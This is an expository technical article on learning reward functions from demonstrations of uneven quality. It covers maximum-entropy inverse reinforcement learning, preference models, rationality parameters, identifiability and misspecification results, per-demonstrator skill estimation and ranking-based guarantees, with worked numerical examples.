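# Learning reward functions from mixed-quality demonstrations

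## Demonstrations, rewards and the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from records of its behaviour. Robotics researchers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to specify. A person performs the task or steers a robot through it, and each recorded attempt is a demonstration. From the demonstrations, an algorithm looks for a reward function, a rule that scores situations by how desirable they are. Another robot can then practise the task using that score as feedback. Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is nearly optimal, but real collections mix successes, half-finished attempts and failures, usually without labels to tell them apart.

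### States, actions and returns

The example throughout is a simulated task from *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent must push three blocks into a coloured zone in a two-dimensional world. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) later used the same task to study demonstrations of uneven quality.

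The *state* is a description of the world at one moment. Here it is 16 numbers: the agent's position and heading and, for each block, its position, its distance from the agent and its distance from the zone. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as turning or driving forward. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. At each step the agent receives a reward, which Mattson and colleagues set to the fraction of the blocks inside the zone at that step. This is the ground-truth reward, which the experimenter knows and the learner has to infer.

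The *return* of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, though many formulations discount later rewards slightly. Suppose that in a 60-step attempt, one block enters the zone after step 20, a second after step 40, and the third never. The first twenty steps earn nothing, the next twenty earn 1/3 each and the last twenty earn 2/3 each, for a return of 20. An agent that delivers all three blocks by step 20 earns 40, so this reward favours speed as well as completion. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return.

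### Why infer a reward instead of copying actions

The obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It needs recorded actions and a learner that can carry them out. Videos show the effects of actions but don't record the actions themselves. The learner's body may also differ from the demonstrator's. The block-pushing world, for example, has four agents: sticks of three lengths, and a gripper with two arms that can close on a block. Zakka and colleagues give a household example. A person asked to put five pens in a cup will probably scoop them all up at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. Copying the hand's motion would be useless to the gripper, but having the pens in the cup is a good outcome for both.

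Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in 2000 that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Rewards learned in practice can be less transferable. Mattson and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards learned from demonstrations were entangled with the way the demonstrator's body moves, and such rewards fit a new body badly.

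### The maximum-entropy model

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Even when the behaviour is optimal, the problem has no single answer, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces inverse reinforcement learning as ill-posed for this reason.

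The most influential way of choosing among the candidates comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by its features (miles of motorway, number of hard left turns and so on) and took its return to be a weighted sum of them. They then asked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of the routes that drivers took. Many distributions do. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. It has the form

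P(trajectory) = exp(β × return) / Z

where a trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, and Z is the sum of exp(β × return) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely.

The 2008 formula has no separate β, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Later papers include β because it is useful as a measure of how rational the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows without limit the probability concentrates on the best trajectories. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the same formula by assuming a person who settles for a result within some margin of the best, where a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

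To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the return is the number of blocks delivered and only four trajectories exist, one for each possible number.

| Blocks delivered | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 64% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| 1 | 25% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 25% | 3% | 0.01% |

Real tasks have far more ways to fail than to succeed. If there are a hundred ways to deliver nothing and still only one way to reach each of the other outcomes, the demonstrator with β = 1 succeeds about 15% of the time, while the one with β = 3 still succeeds 94%.

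The formula fits best where actions have predictable results. Where results are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies the formula by the probability of the random outcomes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead apply the exponential rule to each action in turn, because nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes are random, as on a slippery floor.

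### Where near-optimality enters

The strictest form of IRL, with β infinite, explicitly assumes that the demonstrated trajectory scores at least as high as every alternative. The maximum-entropy model relaxes this assumption by allowing for mistakes, and Ziebart and colleagues offered it as a principled way to handle noisy and imperfect behaviour. However, the way its weights are fitted still assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

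Fitting raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of the feature than the model predicts, lowers it when they contain less, and stops when the two agree. In the example with four trajectories, a random choice would deliver 1.5 blocks on average, but a clumsy demonstrator might deliver only 1.2. Matching 1.2 requires a negative weight, about −0.24, so the inferred reward penalises delivering blocks. If the baseline were actual random driving, which seldom gets a block into the zone, the weight would have the right sign. With either baseline, fitting compares the demonstrator with chance and does not account for what they were trying to do.

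Richer reward functions, such as neural networks that score whole images, have a related problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that maximum-likelihood fitting tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, whether or not it served the task. If half of the attempts end with a block at the edge of the zone, the learned reward is likely to treat the edge as a goal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, object more generally that the maximum-entropy approach, though it tolerates occasional lapses, still searches for a reward that justifies the demonstrations and so ties the learner's performance to the demonstrator's.

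The choice of β matters too. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work mostly left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at one value for every kind of feedback. They proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability the model assigns to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For someone who delivers one block where three were possible, a shortfall of 2, that probability is at most exp(−2β), which is 14% at β = 1 and less than 0.005% at β = 5. So a learner that assumes a very capable demonstrator will nearly rule out the correct reward after a single bad attempt. Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a lower β when in doubt.

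Practitioners have long dealt with imperfect demonstrations by cleaning the data first. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their taxi trips because they were too short, too noisy or went round in circles. This works when someone can recognise a bad trip on sight. According to Kim and colleagues, IRL in 2026 still typically assumes a single optimal demonstrator, even though the data often come from several people with different levels of skill.

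### Comparing two attempts

A person who cannot demonstrate a task well may still be able to tell which of two attempts went better. Such a judgement is a preference label, and the standard way to turn preference labels into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. For attempts A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(return of A) / (exp(return of A) + exp(return of B))

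The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two returns. If a candidate reward function gives attempt A a return of 3 and attempt B a return of 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 88%. Returns of 13 and 11 give the same probability, and equal returns give 50%.

Training works in the other direction, from labels to returns. A neural network scores each frame of an attempt, and the return is the sum of those scores. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the labels people gave more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. For the candidate above, the penalty is 0.13 if the person preferred A and 2.13 if they preferred B. In the second case, training raises B's return relative to A's until B's is higher.

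Jeon and colleagues showed that this is the maximum-entropy model with fewer options to choose from. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, a comparison is a choice between two, and β can multiply the returns in both. Setting β = 0.5 lowers the 88% above to 73%, which describes a less reliable judge. A comparison can be informative even when both attempts are poor.

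### How quality varies

"Mixed quality" covers several different faults, and they do not do the same damage.

Random slips, such as a shaky hand or a push slightly off line, are the mildest errors. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) injected known faults into 40% of the demonstrations of a simulated pick-and-place task and trained policies on them by behavioural cloning. With a mixture of noise, tremor, detours and attempts cut off halfway, the policy succeeded 55% of the time, against 72% with clean data. An automatic outlier filter brought it back to 71%, but results differed by up to 20 points between training runs, so the recovery is suggestive at most. Bedi's explanation, that errors in no particular direction cancel out over many demonstrations, is still plausible. β was designed to describe errors of this kind.

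Other attempts go well but stop before the task is finished. Mattson and colleagues' videos are split evenly by the number of blocks delivered, so many end with the task incomplete. Bedi grouped these attempts with the mild faults, but they can be more serious for reward learning because some methods treat the last frame of each video as an example of success.

Errors from a systematically bad strategy do not average out across demonstrations. In Bedi's second experiment, every faulty demonstration dropped the object partway to the goal. Success fell from 63% with clean data to 36%, and the best of seven filters recovered only about a third of the loss. Biased judgement causes a similar problem. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who care too much about immediate reward and people who overrate the chance of a good outcome. Fitting β to each person's behaviour improved the inferred reward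 for the short-sighted demonstrators but made no difference for the optimists, because their behaviour was not a noisier version of good behaviour under any reward.

Other attempts finish the task in a way the user dislikes. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by crossing a rug or by going round it. Both routes succeed, so a success label cannot distinguish them. A preference for going round rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the value of the goal, which both routes reach. Factory and warehouse data contain many milder cases. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, trained robot policies on successful demonstrations that contained needless detours. The policies kept about 90% of the extra path length, and when 80% of the demonstrations had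 detours, the robot worked 29% more slowly. These policies were cloned without a reward function, but success labels alone would also give a learned reward no basis for penalising the detours.

### Why good demonstrations are hard to collect

Some tasks are hard for people. Brown and colleagues mention fast video games, stock trading and, for non-experts, guiding a robot's arm by hand through a household chore. Much robot data now comes from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot through a headset, a controller or a replica arm, and this equipment adds further difficulties. During data collection for *ImMimic* (2025), a method for learning from human videos, operators of two types of robot hand completed a hammer task in 30% of attempts or fewer. Some motions cannot be demonstrated through the interface at all. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of unscrewing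 something over several turns.

Delay is another obstacle. In a Maniformer experiment, operators steered a simulated arm to a 2 cm target. Their mean time rose from about 13 seconds with no added lag to 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds with 800, as they overshot, waited and corrected. The recordings include all of these corrections. Practice helps, but slowly. Six operators needed five to seven weeks to go from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030.

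Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* that operators commonly learn only whether the task succeeded, so a successful but jerky or stalling attempt counts as good until someone reviews the data. They built a system that comments on each attempt right after it ends. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received the comments improved faster, which is encouraging but rests on one person.

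Even an expert's demonstration can mislead if the expert has information that the camera doesn't record. The Maniformer team placed a block outside the robot's view and had operators who knew its position reach for it with the nearer arm. Policies trained on those recordings chose the nearer arm about half the time. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look, the resulting policies chose correctly in all 30 trials.

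Judging a task is often easier than doing it. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to steer an agent through a grid and to compare pairs of finished routes. They made the controls slippery to worsen the demonstrations. The demonstrations were poor, as intended, but the comparisons were close to optimal.

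## Theory of why inference from imperfect behaviour fails

When most demonstrators share an error, the usual way of fitting a reward treats it as part of the goal.

### Two routes to a shelf

Suppose a robot can reach a shelf by two routes, and the better one is worth 1 unit more under the ground-truth reward. In 100 recorded runs the demonstrators take the worse route 70 times, perhaps out of habit or because it looks shorter at the start. With only two trajectories to choose from, the maximum-entropy model becomes

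P(worse route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the return of the worse route minus the return of the better one. The true gap is −1. Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the gap that makes the 100 recorded runs most probable. The quantity to maximise is 70 ln P + 30 ln(1 − P), which peaks at P = 0.7, where the model's probability equals the observed frequency. Solving for the gap gives

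gap = ln(70/30) / β

This is about 0.85 in favour of the worse route at β = 1, 0.17 at β = 5 and 1.7 at β = 0.5. No positive β changes its sign.

Recording more runs makes the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it. At β = 1, the standard error is about 0.22 with 100 runs and 0.02 with 10,000 runs in the same proportions.

The damage depends on how an agent uses the learned reward. An agent that picks routes with the fitted probabilities copies the demonstrators and takes the worse route 70% of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) proves a general version of this. If IRL treats equal numbers of recordings from several suboptimal people as the work of one expert, the policy it recovers earns exactly what those people earned on average. Reinforcement learning, however, usually searches for the highest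 learned return. Here the worse route has the highest learned return, so the optimised agent takes it every time and loses 1 unit per run, while the demonstrators lost 0.7 on average.

Kim and colleagues produced the same failure in a 20 × 20 grid world with 20 portals that move an agent across the map. Each demonstrator knew how to use a different portal and ignored the rest. Twenty demonstrators together covered every portal, but at any given portal 19 of them behaved as if it were not there. Kim and colleagues fitted a maximum-entropy reward with β fixed at 1 and measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible score under that reward, where 0 is perfect. The shortfall was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with twenty. A method that also used a declared bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality recovered most of the missing information, so the demonstrations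 did contain it.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the rest. The maximum-entropy score ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 32% of the time, whereas a score that gave every answer the same value would have been right 50% of the time.

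### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from rationality

The 70 runs determine only the product of β and the gap, which must equal about 0.85. A gap of −0.85 with β = −1 therefore fits as well as a gap of 0.85 with β = 1. If β is negative, the demonstrators tend to choose the worse route. The runs also fit demonstrators who have no preference at all and simply behave this way.

| What the demonstrators want | How they choose | Predicted share taking the worse route |
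|---|---|---|
| The worse route, by 0.85 | Seek reward, with noise (β = 1) | 70% |
| The better route, by 0.85 | Avoid reward, with noise (β = −1) | 70% |
| Nothing in particular | Take the worse route 70% of the time under any reward | 70% |

Most methods exclude the second and third rows by assuming that β is positive. In this example, if β cannot go below zero, the best fit for the correct reward is β = 0, which treats the demonstrators as choosing at random. The recorded runs are then about 3,700 times less probable than under the false reward in the first row.

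*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The paper splits a person into a reward function and a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed behaviour.

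IRL has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward, for instance, does not change which behaviour is best, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes much of the remaining ambiguity. Watching an agent of unknown rationality does not help in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward compatible with the evidence would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

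Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour fails to identify their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is a planner that ignores the reward. Another is a perfectly rational person whose reward is 1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any explanation gives another that fits equally well and is only two minus signs longer. An explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to record the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and an accurate explanation would have to include that difference.

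The claim about length is the weaker part of the argument. Program length depends on the programming language, so the theorems hold only for languages in which operations such as negation are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic explanations are long, and they label this a conjecture. The reversal requires much weaker assumptions, since any simplicity measure that ignores a pair of minus signs will fail to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

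They conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how rational they are, which cannot be learned from observation. Their example is a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and think her cards are stronger, or she may want her opponent Bob to win and think, from his confidence, that he holds the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each explains the call when paired with the matching belief. Someone who inspected the procedure Alice used to decide could tell the two apart if they knew what each step represented.

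A positive β is also a normative assumption, namely that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This is reasonable for taxi drivers on familiar roads but wrong for the two-route demonstrators. Learning from preference labels and rankings requires a similar assumption about the judge, which is easier to defend when judging is easier than doing the task.

### How much a wrong model of the demonstrator matters

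Assuming a model of the demonstrator makes inference possible, but the model will be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how wrong it can be for the three standard models: perfect optimality, the exponential rule applied to each action (Boltzmann rationality), and a version of the maximum-entropy model for random environments. All three describe people as optimal apart from noise.

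They judge an inferred reward by whether it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. They proved that two rewards give the same ranking only if one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change. The first is multiplication by a positive number. The second, called potential shaping, assigns each state a value, then adds the discounted value of the state the agent enters and subtracts the value of the state it leaves. The third moves reward between the random outcomes of an action without changing the average. A demonstrator's departure from the assumed model is therefore harmless exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model would under one of these equivalent rewards.

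This rule shows why the sign of β matters more than its size. A learner that assumes β = 1 for someone whose true β is 5 infers a reward five times too large, which changes no ranking. If the true β is negative, the inferred reward is multiplied by a negative number, which reverses every ranking. Errors in size are harmless only when the data are unlimited and come from one source, and the reward can take any scale.

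Skalse and Abate's (2024) sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no criterion with a distance between rewards, which is zero only when the two rank policies identically. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. The choice of distance matters because numerically similar rewards can lead to different behaviour. In the two-route example, gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost equal but send an optimising agent down different routes.

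*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, but its first theorem is negative. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, yet inference with that model gives a badly wrong reward. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the model's probabilities only in a tiny region around the recorded actions. In the paper's illustration, under one particular reward, the demonstrator is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to act within such a region. If the region is small enough, the demonstrator and the model are almost identical overall, but the recorded action leads to very different conclusions about the reward depending on which is used for inference.

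Real people are unlikely to err in exactly the situations that were recorded, and Hong and colleagues' second theorem excludes such cases. It assumes, roughly, that once an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again as the parameter rises further. Under that condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the true and assumed behaviour, so a better model of the demonstrator guarantees a smaller bound on the error.

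Hong and colleagues' experiments agreed with their theory. They simulated people who underestimate randomness, people who care too much about immediate reward, and people still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues changed the assumed model from a near-optimal player to one that behaved more like these ten, the error in the inferred landing position shrank without sudden jumps.

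Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and uses a distance measure that can rate opposite rewards as close. They also doubt that anyone knows when the theorem's central condition holds, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails. Mixed-quality data adds another problem, because the theorem guarantees a small error only when the model is nearly right. With a true gap of −1 and β = 1, the model predicts that 73 of 100 runs will take the better route, but only 30 of the recorded runs do, so the theorem does not rule out a large error.

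Assuming the wrong model of a person's irrationality can harm reward inference more than the irrationality itself. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this in *Human irrationality* (2021), using random decision problems and a simulated car. They compared a learner that knew how each simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed noisy rationality at β = 10. The loss from assuming the wrong model was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one of their examples, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is out of sight. A learner that assumes good planning concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as large. A learner that knows the person is short-sighted does not treat the walk as evidence against the distant reward.

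The learner can also be wrong about which options people had. If the better route was closed during most of the 70 runs, the recordings are weak evidence of which route people preferred. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite earlier work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. They also report that attempts to learn people's biases from data, instead of assuming them, have run into serious practical difficulties.

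### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several demonstrators contributed recordings, one repair is to estimate how reliable each of them is from the recordings, without further human input.

Five demonstrators each make 100 runs, choosing between two routes. One takes the better route 90 times, and the other four take it 30 times each. The better route is therefore taken in only 210 of the 500 runs, so a fit with one β for everyone gives the worse route the higher reward. A second fit gives each person a separate β of zero or more but keeps one reward gap between the routes for everyone. If the better route has the higher reward, this fit treats the first person as skilled and the other four as random, with β = 0. If the worse route has the higher reward, it treats the four as moderately skilled and the first person as random. The 500 runs are about 50 times more probable in the first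 case, so the second fit finds the right reward even though only one of the five people usually took the better route.

The success is fragile. If one more person takes the better route 30 times, the wrong account becomes about 75 times more probable. The result also flips if the original four take the worse route 75 times each instead of 70. The estimated β measures how consistent a person is, so a confident, habitual mistake looks the same as expertise. The method therefore needs the consistent demonstrators to be mostly right, and if everyone shares one error, there is no more accurate demonstrator to weight more heavily.

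Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, allows for bias as well as noise. It models each demonstrator as pursuing the true reward plus a personal deviation, with a personal β. The algorithm alternates between predicting each person's behaviour from the current estimates and correcting those estimates. It adjusts each deviation to match that person's behaviour and the shared reward to match everyone's, giving more weight to people with a high β. It lowers a person's β when the predicted behaviour earns more than their actual behaviour under their estimated reward, and raises it when the predicted behaviour earns less.

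Allowing deviations from a shared reward brings back the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because some set of deviations can make any shared reward fit the demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many solutions and that they cannot guarantee finding it. They penalise large deviations to prevent the extreme case, in which the shared reward is zero and the deviations explain everything.

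In the two-route example, with every β fixed at 1, a light squared penalty on the deviations sets the shared gap to the average of the individual gaps, so errors in different directions cancel. But if all five people take the worse route 70 times, the fit gives a shared gap of 0.85 and no deviations. The true values, a shared gap of −1 and a deviation of 1.85 for each person, fit the recordings equally well but incur a larger penalty.

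The published tests mostly do not cover shared errors. In a grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the deviations at random from a distribution centred on zero, so demonstrators could share errors only by chance. Across 121 combinations of noise and bias, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL. In Lunar Lander, with noisy and biased simulated demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for IQ-Learn, the existing IRL method it extends. With clean data, IRLEED and IQ-Learn performed about equally.

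In a test on the Atari game Q*bert, recordings from a trained agent were mixed with recordings of human players, which had different colours and frame rates. IRLEED scored 9,336 on the mixture and 8,049 on the agent's recordings alone, so it learned something from the human recordings, which were nearly useless by themselves. IQ-Learn scored 8,182 on the mixture and 8,092 on the agent's recordings alone. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, IRLEED again beat IQ-Learn on a mixture of expert, mediocre and poor recordings. But it did worse than when it trained on the expert's recording alone, so finding that recording would have helped more than modelling the worse ones.

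IRLEED also requires data on who made each recording and which actions they took. Collections of unlabelled video often lack both. *Confidence weighting* methods score each recording instead of each person and give low-scoring recordings less influence. According to Beliaev and Pedarsani, many of them need the scores in advance, or a subset of recordings known to be expert, so someone must first judge the data. Kim and colleagues mention one such method that learns the scores together with the policy. A method that infers quality from the recordings alone faces the same difficulty as IRLEED if the most common behaviour is wrong.

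### A separate rationality level for each kind of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking people to pursue a reward that the learner already knew. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person watches a robot and chooses when to halt it. Most tests used a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours, each with its own reward. For calibration, the learner received five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. It then inferred an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

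An inferred reward has a regret of 0 if optimising it works as well as optimising the true reward, and 1 if it works no better than acting at random. For simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and fixated on the most intense rewards, the default β = 1 gave a regret of 0.37, the fitted β gave 0.11, and a perfect model of both biases gave 0.05. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the fitted β's gain over the default is fairly clear, but the perfect model's gain over the fitted β is not.

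These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that the size of β does not affect rankings. That finding assumes unlimited data, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' learner had only five pieces of feedback. They also fixed the overall scale of the reward, so the learner could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling. Combining feedback types is another reason to fit β, since a single rescaling cannot correct two types that need different rescalings.

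In the study with seven people, each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. For each reward, the learner fitted β on the other four. Fitting β lowered regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where there was little error to correct. The largest benefit came when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values may be too small, because the 35 trials came from only seven people.

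Knowing β helps a learner choose which feedback to request because the most informative kind depends on β. At a high β, a demonstration is more informative than a comparison because the person has picked it from every possible trajectory. At a low β, a well-chosen comparison can be more informative because it excludes the many trajectories that would reveal little about the reward if picked. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were poor at demonstrating (β = 0.1) and good at comparing (β = 10). Learners that used the default β of 1 to choose their questions inferred worse rewards, even when they interpreted the answers with the correct β. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons can therefore waste questions on people who demonstrate poorly.

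Calibration also gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the known reward supplies information that behaviour alone cannot. If the two-route demonstrators knew which route was better and still took the worse one 70 times, the best-fitting non-negative β would be zero. The learner would then ignore their demonstrations instead of learning the wrong reward from them. This works only if the person adopts the calibration reward as their own and errs in the same way when pursuing their real goal. For simulated people who overrate the chance of good outcomes, the fitted β varied between rewards, which partly explains why fitting β did not help in their case. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that giving someone a known goal may be difficult outside a laboratory. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the same choice model to six kinds of feedback, including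 ratings and corrections, and each additional kind may need its own calibration.

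## Theory of what rankings and quality bounds add

Demonstrations alone do not show whether a habit that most demonstrators share is part of the goal. A ranking of the demonstrations, or a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, can help to settle this by ruling out candidate rewards. The theory concerns how many candidates are ruled out and whether the true reward is among those left.

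### When a learner can beat its demonstrators

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition under which a learned policy must earn more than the demonstrations did on average. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features and scale the weights so that their sizes add up to at most 1. The features can be as complex as the activations of a neural network. The learned policy beats the demonstrators if

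best return − demonstrators' return > feature gap + 2 × reward error / (1 − γ)

The left side is the room for improvement, measured with the ground-truth reward. The *reward error* is the largest difference between the learned and true rewards in any state. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so dividing by 1 − γ adds up the error over a whole attempt. The 2 covers the worst case, in which the learned reward underrates the best policy everywhere and overrates the learned policy everywhere. The *feature gap* is the largest difference, for any one feature, between the discounted totals that the best policy and the learned policy accumulate.

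The proof splits each policy's true return into the part that the learned reward captures and the accumulated error. The learned policy can then fall short of the best one by no more than the right side of the condition. If the demonstrators fall short by more than that, the learned policy is ahead of them. (The last line of the printed proof has a minus sign before the error term, but the steps leading to it give the plus.)

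Suppose γ = 0.99, the best policy earns 90 and the demonstrators earn 60. A reward error of 0.1 contributes 2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 20, so the guarantee holds if the feature gap is below 10. If the demonstrators earn 85 instead, the guarantee requires a reward error below 0.025 even when the feature gap is zero.

The feature gap term is needed only because reinforcement learning may not find the best policy for the learned reward. If it does, the truly best policy cannot score higher under that reward, and the term can be dropped. The condition involves only states and features, so the learner's actions and movements may differ from the demonstrators' as long as both share a state space.

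For a fixed reward error, the condition is easier to meet with worse demonstrators, but worse demonstrators usually make that error larger. A learner also cannot check the condition, because both the best return and the reward error depend on the hidden reward. In practice, a learner needs an accurate reward to beat the demonstrators, and Brown and colleagues use rankings to help it learn one.

### What a ranking rules out

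Their first argument uses a single choice among three exits, one good, one mediocre and one terrible. An expert takes the good exit. A reward of 1 for that exit and 0 for both others explains the choice perfectly, but it doesn't distinguish the mediocre exit from the terrible one. If the good exit closes, an agent with this reward has no reason to avoid the terrible one. A ranking of all three exits rules out this reward, and a strict ranking also rules out a constant reward.

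The general result measures *reward ambiguity*, the volume of the set of feature weights that fit the evidence. If attempt A is better than attempt B, the weighted sum of A's features must be at least as large as that of B's. Each comparison therefore restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. An optimal demonstration gives one such constraint for every alternative to it. A complete ranking of all policies gives the same constraints plus those among the alternatives, so it never leaves more ambiguity than an optimal demonstration does.

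Rankings can leave the same set of possible reward functions as demonstrations. With only two routes to a shelf, for example, ranking the better route first gives the same information as demonstrating it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that rankings leave a strictly smaller set whenever the demonstrations leave the order of at least one pair of suboptimal attempts undetermined.

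That result assumes unlimited feedback. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five pieces of feedback of each type in a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards. But their demonstrators are perfect, so each demonstration is better than all its alternatives. Assuming the same of an imperfect demonstration would exclude the true reward. A mixed-quality collection can instead supply an ordering of imperfect attempts, provided someone judges that ordering correctly.

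### How many comparisons it takes

Brown and colleagues also estimated how fast comparisons reduce ambiguity. If each random comparison removes half of the remaining false rewards, then cutting the ambiguity by x% takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons. A 90% cut takes 4, a 99% cut takes 7 and a 99.9% cut takes 10, after rounding up.

The halving is an approximation and can be a poor one. A random comparison removes about half of all possible rewards at first, but the rewards that remain are then mostly close to the true one. They order most pairs correctly, so most further comparisons don't rule them out. With two features and comparisons in random directions, the expected share left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), not 1/2ᵏ. On average, seven comparisons leave 12.5% of the rewards, and it takes 99 to remove 99%.

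With a hundred features, each of the first seven comparisons almost exactly halves the remaining volume of possible rewards, because almost every false reward is about equally far from the true one. Together they cut the volume by about 99%, but they constrain at most seven directions, so at least 93 independent changes to the weights would not affect any of them.

Random comparisons are also unavailable in practice, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation assumes pairs drawn uniformly from every trajectory the environment allows, with each pair ranked by the true reward. A real dataset contains only the trajectories people recorded. Generating others requires control of the robot or a simulator, and ranking them requires the true reward or a person who judges without error. Their method, D-REX, instead adds increasing noise to a policy cloned from the demonstrations and assumes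 that more noise means worse performance. Its comparisons come from one policy and its degraded versions, so they are far from random.

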